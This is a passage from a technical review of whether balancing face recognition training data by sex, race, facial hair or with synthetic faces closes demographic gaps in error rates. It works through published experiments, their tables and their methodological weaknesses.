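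It isn't obvious how to apply the theorem to face recognition, because it compares members of two groups who share a correct answer. In face recognition the correct answer is a person's identity, which no two people share. The Innovatrics algorithm almost never confuses a Ghanaian with a Pole, which suggests that it places the two populations far apart and that each would benefit from its own data, but only experiments that retrain face recognition networks can settle whether they would.

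Even when the mix matters, equal shares may not be necessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an idealised classifier for 117,649 mixes of four groups. The balanced mix gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups, and the best tenth of all mixes, some of them substantially unequal, gave at least 91.8%. However, an average can hide a gap between groups, and the calculation assumes that the four groups are about equally hard to classify.

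The calculation also shows that an unequal mix can do harm even without a shortage of samples. The classifier minimises its total errors, so it relies on cues that work for the largest groups. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training can pass through a long stage in which the model learns mainly the majority's traits, and derives a minimum for the additional training required. A developer who stops too early could mistake the resulting errors for a sign of too little minority data.

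### New people or new photographs

The equations do not define what counts as a sample in face recognition. Suppose a developer has 10 photographs of each of 1,000 East African people and can afford 10,000 more photographs. The developer could take 10 more of each person, or 10 of each of 1,000 new people.

| Training set | Pairs of photos of the same person | Pairs of different people |
|---|---|---|
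| 1,000 people, 10 photos each | 45,000 | 499,500 |
| 1,000 people, 20 photos each | 190,000 | 499,500 |
| 2,000 people, 10 photos each | 90,000 | 1,999,000 |

From more photographs of the same people, the network mostly learns how one face varies with age, lighting and pose, which should help it recognise two pictures of one person and so reduce false non-matches. From photographs of new people, it learns more of the ways East Africans differ from one another, which it needs to avoid false matches. NIST's largest gaps are in false matches, so photographs of new people are probably the better ones to add.

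Adding people and adding images per person both have diminishing returns. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026), accuracy generally improved with the number of people in the training set, but the gains shrank beyond 100,000 people. *Vec2Face* (2024), which describes a generator of synthetic faces, reports that accuracy rose as images per person increased from 5 to 80 and then levelled off. These results are for overall accuracy, and a group with only a few thousand people in the training set may still improve quickly as data is added.

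Researchers know less about whether data from more people can replace more data from each person, or the reverse. *Impact of Data Breadth and Depth on Performance of Siamese Neural Network* (2025), a study of recognising people by their typing, notes that the face networks FaceNet and DeepFace took opposite approaches. FaceNet trained on about 8 million people, and DeepFace on about 4,000 people with roughly 1,000 photographs each. Both were accurate, but their designs differed too much for a fair comparison of the data.

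### Average errors and rare errors

These learning curves describe average errors, which are common enough to measure easily, while false matches are rare by design. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) notes that results on an older test typically implied false match rates of 1% to 5%, but only rates of about one in 100,000 or one in a million are meaningful for a collection of a million faces.

At such rates, even a small remaining difference in scores matters. In the earlier example, a shift in scores gave group B 43 times as many false matches as group A. If more data removed three-quarters of that shift, group B would still have 2.8 times as many.

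More data could also improve a network's average performance without reducing false matches much. False matches come from the few pairs of people that the network scores as most similar, and it can get better at separating typical pairs while still confusing those.

Rare errors also make the floor harder to estimate. A test set of 1,000 people with one photograph each contains about 500,000 pairs of different people. At a false match rate of 3 in 100,000, a researcher would expect only about 15 false matches to use in judging whether the curve had levelled off.

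## Does training on equal numbers of women and men close the gap between them?

Public training sets for face recognition usually contain more men than women. MS1MV2, a cleaned collection of about 5.8 million celebrity photographs used to train many academic networks, is about 27% female. This imbalance could explain why error rates are higher for women, and it is easier to test than most explanations because researchers can find enough photographs of both sexes to vary the mix while keeping the training set the same size.

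In experiments so far, training on equal numbers of women and men has at best narrowed the gap. A mostly female training set can close it, but largely by making the network worse at recognising men.

### Equal numbers of people and photographs

Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, first measured the gap with ArcFace, a widely used open-source network trained on the MS1MV2 dataset. They tested it on mugshots of white and Black Americans and on portraits taken at the University of Notre Dame. Images of two different women tended to get higher similarity scores than images of two different men, and images of the same woman tended to get lower scores than images of the same man. This puts women at a disadvantage on both false matches and false non-matches. At the threshold that gave men a false match rate of 1 in 100,000,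 women's rate was about 1 in 10,000, so a system with one threshold for everybody would falsely match women about ten times as often as men.

They then trained two new networks on balanced versions of MS1MV2 and of VGGFace2, another celebrity collection. Each version had exactly as many women as men, and as many photographs of each. To compare the results they used d-prime, which measures how far apart a group's genuine and impostor scores are:

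d-prime = (mean genuine score − mean impostor score) / √(average of the two variances)

A higher d-prime means the network better separates genuine pairs from impostor pairs. On the mugshots of Black Americans, the original ArcFace had a d-prime of 10.3 for men and 8.7 for women. With either balanced training set, women's genuine and impostor scores were still closer together than men's on every test set. The difference in d-prime between men and women shrank only on the Notre Dame portraits.

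This comparison didn't isolate the effect of balancing, because the new networks also had fewer layers than the original ArcFace (50 instead of 100) and were trained on fewer photographs.

### Seven mixes of women and men

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, controlled the comparison much better. They used one 50-layer network design (ResNet-50) throughout and made seven training sets from each of the same two collections. One was the full collection, and one was balanced by discarding the surplus men. The other five were smaller sets of equal size that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% female. For MS1MV2, each of these five had about 22,500 people and 1.9 million photographs.

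They trained 42 networks, using each of three loss functions on every training set. A loss function measures a network's error during training. Softmax loss is lower when the network correctly sorts photographs by person. Combined margin loss is a stricter version that also requires some space between one person's embeddings and another's. Triplet loss is lower when the network places two photographs of one person closer together than photographs of two different people.

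The test photographs were American mugshots, the Notre Dame portraits, and IJB-B, a collection of celebrity photographs and video frames of widely varying quality. Albiero and colleagues reported the share of genuine pairs that each network accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The table shows the corresponding false non-match rate for the mugshots, using MS1MV2 and combined margin loss, the most accurate combination.

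| Women in the training set | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | 5.06% | 0.19% | 2.12% |
| 25% | 0.79% | 3.49% | 0.22% | 1.42% |
| 50% | 0.76% | 2.55% | 0.28% | 1.56% |
| 75% | 1.41% | 2.43% | 0.57% | 1.15% |
| 100% | 9.09% | 2.29% | 5.21% | 1.65% |

With equal numbers, white women still had 3.4 times the error rate of white men, and Black women had 5.6 times that of Black men. The gap was smallest when the training set was 75% female, but women still had about twice the error rate of men. The 75% set also gave the smallest gap on the Notre Dame portraits and on IJB-B. (The paper's abstract says that a set with more men minimises the gap, but its tables and conclusion say the opposite.)

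The best training mix for women varied by test set. It was all-female for the white mugshots, 75% female for the Black mugshots, equal for IJB-B, and 25% female for the Notre Dame portraits. The Notre Dame result means little, because the networks trained on the five mixes each recognised at least 99.8% of the women's genuine pairs. On IJB-B, the equal mix gave both sexes their best results but also the widest gap of the five mixes. The network accepted 52% of men's genuine pairs and 27% of women's.

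The weaker combinations of loss function and collection showed a similar pattern. Of the 24 combinations of loss function, training collection and test set, 18 had their smallest gap when the training set was 75% or 100% female. Equal numbers of women and men gave the smallest gap in four, all on the Notre Dame portraits. One combination failed completely on IJB-B, so its gap there is meaningless.

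An all-male training set gave the best results for men in at least 20 of the 24 combinations, while an all-female set gave the best results for women in only about a quarter of them.

Albiero and colleagues also checked whether race or age could explain these results. According to their classifiers, racial makeup was almost the same across the five sets. The all-male set had somewhat fewer people aged 16 to 29 and more aged 50 to 69, but about half the photographs in every set showed people aged 30 to 49. A bigger weakness is that they apparently trained each network only once, so some of the small differences between mixes may be due to chance.

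### Why the gap narrows

For a developer whose training data is about a quarter female, as MS1MV2 is, the relevant change in the table is from 25% to 50% female. That change reduced the gap between white men and white women by a third, from 2.7 percentage points to 1.8, nearly all of it through fewer errors on women. It did not reduce the gap between Black men and Black women, which went from 1.2 points to 1.3.

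Raising women's share of the training data from 50% to 75% narrowed the gap between white men and women by another 0.77 points, but 0.65 points of that came from more errors on men. Among Black people, more than half of the narrowing came from fewer errors on women. Moussi and colleagues found a more extreme case in face detection, where leaving women's faces out of the training data narrowed the gap even though the detector became worse at finding women.

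In the larger sets, women's results depend heavily on photographs of men. The balanced version of MS1MV2 contains the same 22,499 women as the all-female set, plus an equal number of men. Adding the men cut the error rate from 2.29% to 0.91% for white women and from 1.65% to 0.41% for Black women. The network evidently learns things from men's faces that help it recognise women, but some of the gain may come from longer training, since the larger sets also got twice as many training steps.

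Discarding men is a poor way to balance a dataset. The full MS1MV2 dataset contains the same women as the balanced version and about 37,000 more men. With combined margin loss, the error rate for white women was 0.61% after training on the full set and 0.91% after training on the balanced one. The gap between white men and women was also slightly larger after balancing, at 0.56 percentage points instead of 0.42.

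Softmax loss gave the opposite result. Discarding the surplus men improved accuracy for both sexes on every test set, and with VGGFace2 it cut the error rate for Black women from 30% to 15%. So balancing helped most with a loss function that was less accurate to begin with. Someone who tested only softmax would have concluded that balancing works rather well, although accuracy was still higher for men.

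Mislabelled photographs may matter more than the balance of women and men in the training data. VGGFace2 with combined margin loss failed on IJB-B, accepting only 0.01% of genuine pairs for either sex. Albiero and colleagues cut MS1MV2 down to as many people as VGGFace2, with far fewer photographs, and the resulting network accepted 42% of men's genuine pairs and 21% of women's. They suspect that VGGFace2 has too many wrong labels for a loss function that requires a margin between different people.

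### What the accuracy figures leave out

NIST found its largest gaps in error rates other than these. The results for the seven mixes appear to be based on a separate threshold for each sex, so they can't show whether balancing the training data reduced the extra false matches among women in a system with one threshold.

The evidence on false matches is more limited. In the first study by Albiero and colleagues, women's impostor scores remained higher after balancing, but the paper shows this only as curves. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) compares ArcFace with a network trained on balanced data. On the original test photographs, balancing brought women's and men's impostor scores closer together only for Black Americans. On test photographs chosen so that hair covered similar amounts of the face, balancing brought the impostor scores closer together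 but moved the genuine scores further apart.

Balancing may therefore reduce the gap in false matches in some cases. Because false matches are so sensitive to small shifts in impostor scores, that gap could shrink a lot with little change in d-prime. These papers don't show how large the effect would be at a fixed threshold.

### The same experiment with searches

Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) ran an independent test on searches in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*. They used CelebA, a third celebrity collection, and trained six networks by combining three designs of different sizes with two loss functions. Every training set had 3,967 people and about 70,000 photographs, and the share of women rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then took each photograph in a balanced test set and checked whether the most similar other photograph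 showed the same person. This measure has no threshold that could create or hide a gap.

When trained on equal numbers of women and men, all six networks made 1.5 to 1.6 times as many errors on women as on men. Raising the share of women in the training data from 30% to 50% reduced the gap, measured in percentage points, by 25% to 37%. That is close to the one-third reduction for white Americans in the seven-mix study, though part of it came from men's accuracy falling.

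Women's and men's error rates were nearly equal when the training set was 90% female. Raising women's share from 50% to 90% lowered men's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points and changed women's by less than 1 point in either direction.

Raising the share of women in the training data from zero to 10% improved accuracy on women by about 4 to 7 points, depending on the network, which was much more than later increases did. This is consistent with error on women falling steeply at first and then levelling off at a higher minimum than error on men.

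Cherepanova and colleagues also varied the number of photographs per person, keeping the numbers of women and men equal. With equal numbers of photographs, the networks still made 1.6 to 1.75 times as many errors on women, so balancing photographs, like balancing people, did not close the gap. The gap was smallest when about 80% of the photographs showed women.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested untrained networks, whose settings were random, on equal numbers of women and men. The networks were more accurate on men. Training data cannot explain that gap, so it must come from the photographs, the faces or the design of the network. One possible cause is that women's hair more often hides part of the face.

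The same results also show how a developer could miss much of the gap. Developers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, which gives both the same mix of women and men. But in a search, having fewer women in the database also makes errors on women rarer. One network trained on 90% men made 2.6 times as many errors on women as on men in a balanced test, but only 1.5 times as many when the test set was also 90% male. A developer using the second test would have greatly underestimated the gap and seen little benefit from fixing the training data.

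### Balancing facial hair instead of sex

A training set with equal numbers of women and men can still be unbalanced on a more specific attribute, such as hairstyle. If that imbalance is why balancing by sex fails to close the gap, balancing the more specific attribute should work better.

Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, tried this with beards and moustaches. They found 5,000 men in a large public collection who each had at least 12 clean-shaven photographs and 12 with facial hair. Every training set had 12 photographs of each man and the same 60,000 photographs of 5,000 women. Only the share of the men's photographs that showed facial hair changed, from none to all. The control is unusually tight because every training set contained the same people.

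They trained each version five times and tested it on mugshots. The table gives the average d-prime for pairs of white men.

| Men's training photographs | Both clean-shaven | One of each | Both with facial hair | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with facial hair | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 | 0.98 |
| Half and half | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 | 0.65 |
| All clean-shaven | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 | 0.60 |

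The balanced set was the best or almost the best for every kind of pair, but the differences between kinds remained. Among white men, training on the clean-shaven set made these differences slightly smaller because the network became worse at matching bearded men. Among Black men, the difference was 0.82 with the balanced set and 0.58 with the clean-shaven one. Ozturk and colleagues found no mix that substantially changed the gap. Pasting beards or random pixels onto clean-shaven training photographs didn't remove it either.

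Accuracy also depended on how facial hair was balanced in the training data. In some training sets each man appeared both with and without facial hair, and in others half the men were always clean-shaven and half never were. The networks were always more accurate when the same man appeared both ways. When an attribute can change from one photograph to the next, developers should therefore vary it across each person's photographs, but this isn't possible with sex or race.

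More data didn't close the gap either. Ozturk and colleagues compared their balanced network, trained on 120,000 photographs, with public networks trained on up to 12 million. The public networks had a higher d-prime for every kind of pair, but the difference between the highest and lowest d-prime across both races grew from 1.0 to about 3.1. It grew because the large networks gained less on the hardest pairs, white men with facial hair in only one of the two photographs. The gap in errors didn't necessarily triple, since errors become very rare when d-prime is high.

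The experiment is good evidence that balancing training data on a specific attribute doesn't automatically equalise accuracy across groups that differ in it. It is weaker evidence about the gap between women and men, because it didn't balance women's hairstyles and all the test pairs were male.

### Larger and newer networks

All these networks were trained on small datasets by commercial standards. The largest balanced set had about 45,000 people, compared with the 8 million that Google used for FaceNet. A larger balanced set would probably reduce the gap in percentage points. With MS1MV2, doubling the balanced set from about 22,500 people to 45,000 cut the gap between white men and women from 1.8 points to 0.6, though the ratio fell much less, from 3.4 to 2.6.

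Later networks still have the gap. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review by the teams behind several of these studies, reports that a newer ArcFace model trained on Glint-360K was more accurate overall but had the same demographic differences. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that women's false match rate was 1.7 to 2.7 times men's on two sets of real faces. Neither result comes from changing the mix of training data, so they show only that the gap has persisted through several improvements in the technology. All the rebalancing experiments described above used convolutional networks, and newer transformer designs could respond differently.

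The closest to a contrary result comes from a study of artificial faces. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, generated about 500,000 images of 10,000 invented people, roughly balanced by sex, race and age. A network trained on these images had smaller differences in accuracy between groups (4.3 points) than two networks trained on other synthetic sets (6.8 and 8.7 points). But its average accuracy on five standard tests was only 76%, compared with 88% and 94% for the other two. *SynthFaces* also doesn't report results for women and men separately, and at least one of the comparison networks had a different design.

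The other fairness measure divides the worst group's false non-match rate by the overall rate, which can make inaccurate networks look fairer than they are. If a network misses 90% of all genuine pairs, the worst group's rate can't be more than 1.11 times the overall rate, because no group's rate can exceed 100%. The balanced network's nearly perfect score of 1.01 may be partly due to its high error rate for everyone.

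Synthetic data doesn't reliably favour men, however. In *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025), a network trained on a synthetic set called IDiff-Face was more accurate for women than for men in six of eight comparisons within a racial group. The paper also notes that synthetic training data generally produces more bias than real data.

Balancing has had clearer success in deepfake detection. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compares detectors trained on balanced and unbalanced sets of 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos, with the same number of people and the same mix of video generators. Detectors trained on the balanced sets performed better and had smaller disparities. The sets differed in their balance of sex, race and age together, so the benefit may not come from balancing women and men. Deepfake detectors also classify videos rather than recognize people, so the result may not carry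 over to face recognition.

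## Does training on racially balanced faces, real or synthetic, close the gaps between races?

Balancing a training set by race usually narrows the gaps between races but hasn't closed them in any experiment so far. Balancing by race should have more effect than balancing by sex, because public training sets are more lopsided by race. CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 500,000 celebrity photographs, is 41% female. By race, it is 84.5% Caucasian, 11.3% African, 2.6% Asian and 1.6% Indian, according to *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025).

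### The case for balancing

The idea is older than deep networks. For *Face Recognition Performance* (2012), Klare, Burge and colleagues trained one algorithm several times on mugshots from a Florida sheriff's office, using a different racial group each time. The algorithm compared each pixel with its neighbours to find patterns in small patches of a face, then learned from the training photographs which patterns distinguish people. The researchers suspected that an algorithm trained mostly on white faces would discard patterns useful for telling Black people apart.

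The table gives false non-match rates when each group's false match rate is 1 in 1,000. The test used two photographs each of about 8,000 Black people and 8,000 white people.

| Training photographs | Black people | White people | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people only | 24.6% | 15.5% | 9.1 |
| All groups equally | 21.6% | 17.0% | 4.6 |
| Black people only | 19.8% | 19.0% | 0.8 |

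Training on a balanced set of faces instead of only white faces halved the error gap between Black and white people. Two-thirds of the narrowing came from fewer errors on Black people and one-third from more errors on white people. Training only on Black faces almost closed the gap, but more than half of the further narrowing came from more errors on white people.

Klare and colleagues also tested the same pixel patterns with no training, and the gap was 5.2 points. No training set can explain that gap, which is close to the 4.6 points that remained after balancing. They concluded that Black people were harder to recognise even with balanced training, though a difference in the photographs could have the same effect. In slides on the same work, Klare, Klontz and colleagues (2012) noted that the three commercial products they tested, all of which did worst on Black people, came from Asia,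 North America and Europe.

Klare and colleagues still recommended balanced training for general use. They also suggested keeping several versions of an algorithm, each trained on one group, so that a police analyst could pick the version that fits the person in the photograph.

Evidence on deep networks came later. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) still reported no relevant results in the literature, although Wang, Deng and colleagues had already run a test in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (2018). Their test set, usually called RFW, has about 3,000 celebrities in each of four groups labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. For each group they picked 6,000 difficult pairs, either two photographs of one person that look different or photographs of two people who look alike. A network's accuracy is the share of pairs it classifies correctly, so guessing would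 score 50%.

They then trained two networks of the same design, one on CASIA-WebFace and one on a new set called Equalizedface, which has 3,500 people from each group. Wang and Deng (2019) later released two larger sets in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. BUPT-Globalface has 38,000 people in roughly the proportions of the world's population, and BUPT-Balancedface has 7,000 from each group. The table gives error rates on the difficult pairs for networks trained with ArcFace's loss function, which requires a margin between different people.

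| Training set | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 7.9% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 15.1% | 8.2 |
| Equalizedface | 6.1% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% | 3.3 |
| BUPT-Globalface | 2.6% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 3.5 |
| BUPT-Balancedface | 3.8% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 2.5 |

The first two rows show what is probably the best published result for balancing real photographs by race. The gap fell by 59%, and every group had fewer errors. Balance can't be the whole reason, because errors on Caucasian faces fell even though Equalizedface has roughly a third as many Caucasian photographs as CASIA-WebFace. Equalizedface also has about 40% more people and 18% more photographs in total, and its photographs may be cleaner or more like those in the test.

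In the last two rows, the gap narrowed by a point, but only because errors on Caucasian faces rose. The highest error rate of any group went from 6.1% to 6.3%. Errors on Asian faces also rose after balancing, probably because an equal split includes fewer Asian people than a split by world population. BUPT-Balancedface also has 10,000 fewer people and about 700,000 fewer photographs, which may have raised errors for every group.

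With softmax loss, which requires no margin, the same switch cut the gap from 5.6 points to 3.0 and reduced errors for all three non-Caucasian groups. Balancing by sex had also helped most with softmax. Wang and Deng narrowed the gap further with a loss function that adjusts the margin for each race.

### Keeping the number of people fixed

Wang and Deng also ran a cleaner comparison, with 12,000 people in every training set and softmax loss throughout. They lowered the Caucasian share from 70% to 40% and raised each of the other three groups from 10% to 20%. The gap in error rates between Caucasian and African faces fell from 7.7 points to 5.5. The error rate on African faces fell only from 17.0% to 15.8%, and the rest of the reduction came from a 1.0-point rise in the error rate on Caucasian faces. Wang and Deng didn't test an equal split in this series.

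One reason for such a modest effect is that training on other groups' faces also helps a network recognize a given group. Wang and colleagues trained separate networks on 7,000 people from a single group and compared them with the network trained on 3,500 people from each of the four groups. Error rates for Caucasian and African faces were almost the same either way. The error rate for Asian faces was slightly lower with the all-Asian set (8.7% against 9.4%), while the rate for Indian faces was clearly higher with the all-Indian set (9.6% against 7.0%). Adding 10,500 people from other groups therefore helped about as much as adding 3,500 from the same group, and it helped more for Indian faces.

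### Is an unequal mix better than an equal one?

If some groups' faces are more useful for training than others', the fairest mix might not be an equal one. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 89 mixes of the four groups in BUPT-Balancedface. Every mix had 5,000 people and 18 photographs of each. They measured bias as the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the four groups' accuracies on RFW.

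The equal mix had a variance of 13.5. A mix with 30% African faces and about 23% from each other group had a variance of 8.2 and the same average accuracy of 74.8%. Even a set with only African faces had a lower variance than the equal mix, at 8.8. Gwilliam and colleagues concluded that skewing a training set towards African faces makes a network fairer than balancing the set does.

The full results from Gwilliam and colleagues give reasons to doubt the 30% figure. Of the 22 mixes closest to equal, 21 had a lower variance than the equal mix. One of those 21 had extra Caucasian faces (30%), although larger Caucasian shares clearly made the variance worse. The equal mix probably got an unlucky result, since they apparently trained only one network on each mix, and it would be odd if almost any move away from equality improved fairness. The 22 nearby mixes had an average variance of 11.4, and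 the equal mix's 13.5 and the 30% African mix's 8.2 could both differ from about that value by chance.

Results from larger skews are less vulnerable to this problem, and they support a weaker version of the finding. The gap between the best and worst groups was 9.0 points with the equal mix. It was 8.5, 8.7 and 7.9 points with 40%, 60% and 100% African faces, and 10.1, 11.7 and 17.7 points with the same shares of Caucasian faces. Favouring African faces therefore changes the gap little and may narrow it slightly, while favouring Caucasian faces widens it considerably.

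Training on 25% African and 75% Asian faces gave the lowest variance, 0.6, and a gap of only 1.9 points, but accuracy was lower for all four groups than with the equal mix. Caucasian accuracy fell the most, from 80.7% to 72.1%.

The results may also reflect a difference in scale between the training and test photographs. A training set that was half African and half Caucasian gave better results on Asian and Indian faces than the equal mix did, and a network trained only on Caucasian faces recognised Asian faces better (76.4%) than one trained only on Asian faces (71.8%). Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that Asian and Indian faces fill more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test photographs. They describe resizing the photographs but not cropping them to the face, so their networks may have learned from Asian and Indian faces at the wrong scale.

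Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, used the same training and test sets but cropped and aligned every face first. Their Asian-only network scored 89.2% on Asian faces and their Caucasian-only network scored 77.7%, so the odd ranking disappeared. Their African-only network also had a gap of 11.1 points, compared with 2.6 for their balanced network, though it was trained on only a quarter as many people. Among the four networks trained on one group, the African-only network still had the highest average accuracy across all groups and the smallest gap.

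Gwilliam and colleagues' results are good evidence that equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy, but weak evidence that developers should favour African faces. They argued that if face size were distorting their results, an even split between African and Caucasian faces would be the fairest mix, and it wasn't. But that split would still leave Asian and Indian faces without good training photographs, so there is no reason to expect it to be the fairest.

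They also compared two ways of adding 12,500 photographs of one group to a balanced set with 10 photographs of each person. They could add 5 photographs of each of the 2,500 people already there, or 10 of each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of the same people raised accuracy much more than adding new people did in 15 of the 16 combinations of added group and test group. This goes against the earlier suggestion that new people are probably the better addition, but that suggestion concerned rare false matches, and accuracy on RFW mixes both kinds of error at thresholds where errors are common. With only 10 photographs per person, a network may also still have a lot to learn about how one face varies.

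### Leaving a group out

Kolla and Savadamuthu trained 15 networks, one on each combination of the four groups in BUPT-Balancedface. They trained another on MS1MV3, a set of about 5 million photographs of 91,000 people, 76% of them Caucasian. The table gives error rates on RFW for six of the 16 networks.

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
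| All four groups | 5.2% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.6 |
| No African faces | 17.0% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 13.0 |
| No Asian faces | 6.3% | 14.4% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 10.7 |
| No Indian faces | 5.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 4.5 |
| No Caucasian faces | 6.4% | 6.1% | 7.9% | 5.3% | 2.6 |
| MS1MV3 (mostly Caucasian) | 3.3% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.6 |

Leaving a group out of the training set entirely greatly increases errors on that group's faces. Errors more than tripled for African faces and rose about two and a half times for Asian faces. They rose less for Indian faces, probably because these are closer to Caucasian faces in the network's embeddings. African faces were the furthest from every other group, which would explain why training on the other groups could not make up for their absence.

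When the training data had no Caucasian faces, Caucasians had the highest error rate. Their usual advantage therefore depends on the training data, as NIST's tests of algorithms from China also suggest. But when all four groups were equally represented, Caucasians still had the lowest error rate, at 3.0%. The other groups' rates were 1.5 to 1.9 times as high.

Which network is better depends on the measure. The network trained on MS1MV3, which is unbalanced, has the same gap in percentage points as the balanced network, but its error rate on the worst group is 3.7 times its rate on the best, compared with 1.9 times for the balanced network. Someone who cares about that ratio would prefer the balanced network, but the MS1MV3 network made fewer errors on every group, so it would be the better choice for reducing mistakes on African, Asian or Indian people.

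MS1MV3 includes about 2,400 Indian people, if their share is the same 2.6% as in the collection it comes from, while the balanced set includes 7,000. Yet the model trained on MS1MV3 had an error rate of 2.7% on Indian faces, compared with 4.5% for the model trained on the balanced set. The large quantity of other people's faces in MS1MV3 seems to have more than made up for the shortage of Indian ones.

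This comparison may make MS1MV3 look better than it is, however, because Kolla and Savadamuthu's network may have trained on some of the people in the test. RFW's photographs and MS1MV3 both come from MS-Celeb-1M. Wang and Deng removed RFW's people from the BUPT sets, but Kolla and Savadamuthu don't mention removing them from MS1MV3.

### How much of the gap remained

The table shows the main results. The gap is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points, with the ratio of the two in brackets. For the mugshots, the gap compares only Black and white people's false non-match rates. The last column shows average accuracy across the groups.

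| Study | Change in the training data | Gap before | Gap after | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klare and colleagues | White people only, to equal groups | 9.1 (1.6) | 4.6 (1.3) | 80.0% to 80.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 85% Caucasian, to equal groups and more people | 8.2 (2.0) | 3.3 (1.5) | 87.3% to 92.1% |
| Wang and Deng | 70% Caucasian to 40%, same number of people | 7.7 (1.8) | 5.5 (1.5) | 86.4% to 86.6% |
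| Wang and Deng | World population mix, to equal groups and fewer people | 3.5 (2.3) | 2.5 (1.6) | 95.4% to 94.6% |
| Gwilliam and colleagues | 60% Caucasian, to equal groups, same number of people | 11.7 (1.7) | 9.0 (1.5) | 75.2% to 74.8% |
| Gwilliam and colleagues | Equal groups, to 60% African, same number of people | 9.0 (1.5) | 8.7 (1.5) | 74.8% to 76.1% |
| Kolla and Savadamuthu | No African faces, to equal groups | 13.0 (4.3) | 2.6 (1.9) | 91.7% to 95.4% |
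| Kolla and Savadamuthu | 76% Caucasian, to equal groups and far fewer photographs | 2.6 (3.7) | 2.6 (1.9) | 97.4% to 95.4% |

The most useful comparisons for a developer with a fixed budget are the two that reduced the Caucasian share and kept the number of people fixed. The gap shrank by 29% in one and 23% in the other, and errors on Caucasian faces rose in both. Adding a group that was missing altogether, or changing the size and quality of the data along with its balance, reduced the gap much more.

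This pattern fits the learning curves described earlier, which start steep and then flatten. Most developers of commercial systems presumably already have some faces from every large population, so their results should be closer to the 23% and 29% than to the 80% reduction from adding African faces to a set with none.

### Synthetic faces

A generator is a network that learns from real photographs to produce new ones. In principle, it can produce as many invented people from each group as a developer wants, so exact balance is easy to achieve. Using synthetic images also avoids collecting photographs of real people without their consent. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) states that properly designed synthetic sets help with both demographic bias and wrong labels.

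However, generators tend to reproduce the skew in their training data. *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023) examined existing synthetic sets and found them about as diverse as the photographs used to train the generators. Networks trained on the synthetic faces had larger gaps than a network trained on real ones. Two well-known generators, DCFace and SFace, rely on CASIA-WebFace, which has very few Asian and Indian faces.

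*SDFR* (2024), the report on a competition on synthetic training data, tested the entries on RFW. It found that comparison networks trained on real faces and those trained on synthetic faces had similar bias.

Those results mostly concern sets that nobody had deliberately balanced. A developer can generate equal numbers of faces for each race, but the faces may not be equally varied. If a generator learned from only a few hundred Indian people, it could still produce 10,000 Indian faces, but many of them might be slight variations on those few hundred. A recognition network trained on them would not learn much about how Indian people differ from one another.

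Some researchers have used balanced synthetic faces to correct a network already trained on real ones. Melzi and others built a synthetic set called GANDiffFace, using one generator to create each person and a second to produce varied pictures of that person. According to *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition*, they used it to reduce sex and racial bias in networks trained on CASIA-WebFace. This seems more promising than replacing the real photographs, because the network keeps what it learned from them.

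In the demographic bias part of the FRCSyn challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2024, the organisers ranked entries by average accuracy minus the standard deviation across groups. This stops a team from winning with a network that is equally inaccurate for all groups. But an entry with 95% accuracy and a standard deviation of 3 points gets the same score as one with 93% and 1 point, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether an entry had a small gap.

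The trade-off was much worse for *SynthFaces*, the balanced synthetic set discussed earlier, which had a smaller gap than two other synthetic sets but much lower accuracy. Its gap of 4.3 points is no smaller than those left after balancing real photographs in several of the experiments above, though the tests differ. Equal accuracy across races is still hard to achieve with synthetic faces, even though they make balanced training sets easy to obtain.

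### Weaknesses of the labels

Most of these experiments rely on the same few datasets, so they share those datasets' faults. To label people in RFW, Wang and colleagues used recorded nationality for Asians and Indians. For Caucasians and Africans, they used Face++, a commercial face analysis product, and checked some uncertain photographs by hand. They kept a person only if the software assigned most of that person's photographs to one race. This rule was likely to exclude people whose appearance doesn't fit neatly into one category.

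Gwilliam and colleagues point out that BUPT's four racial labels sometimes conflict with a person's actual or self-described race. Even accurate labels can hide large differences within such broad categories. In NIST's tests, the Innovatrics algorithm falsely matches two Vietnamese men more than twice as often as two Chinese men, and a training set could have the right number of "Asian" faces but hardly any Vietnamese ones.

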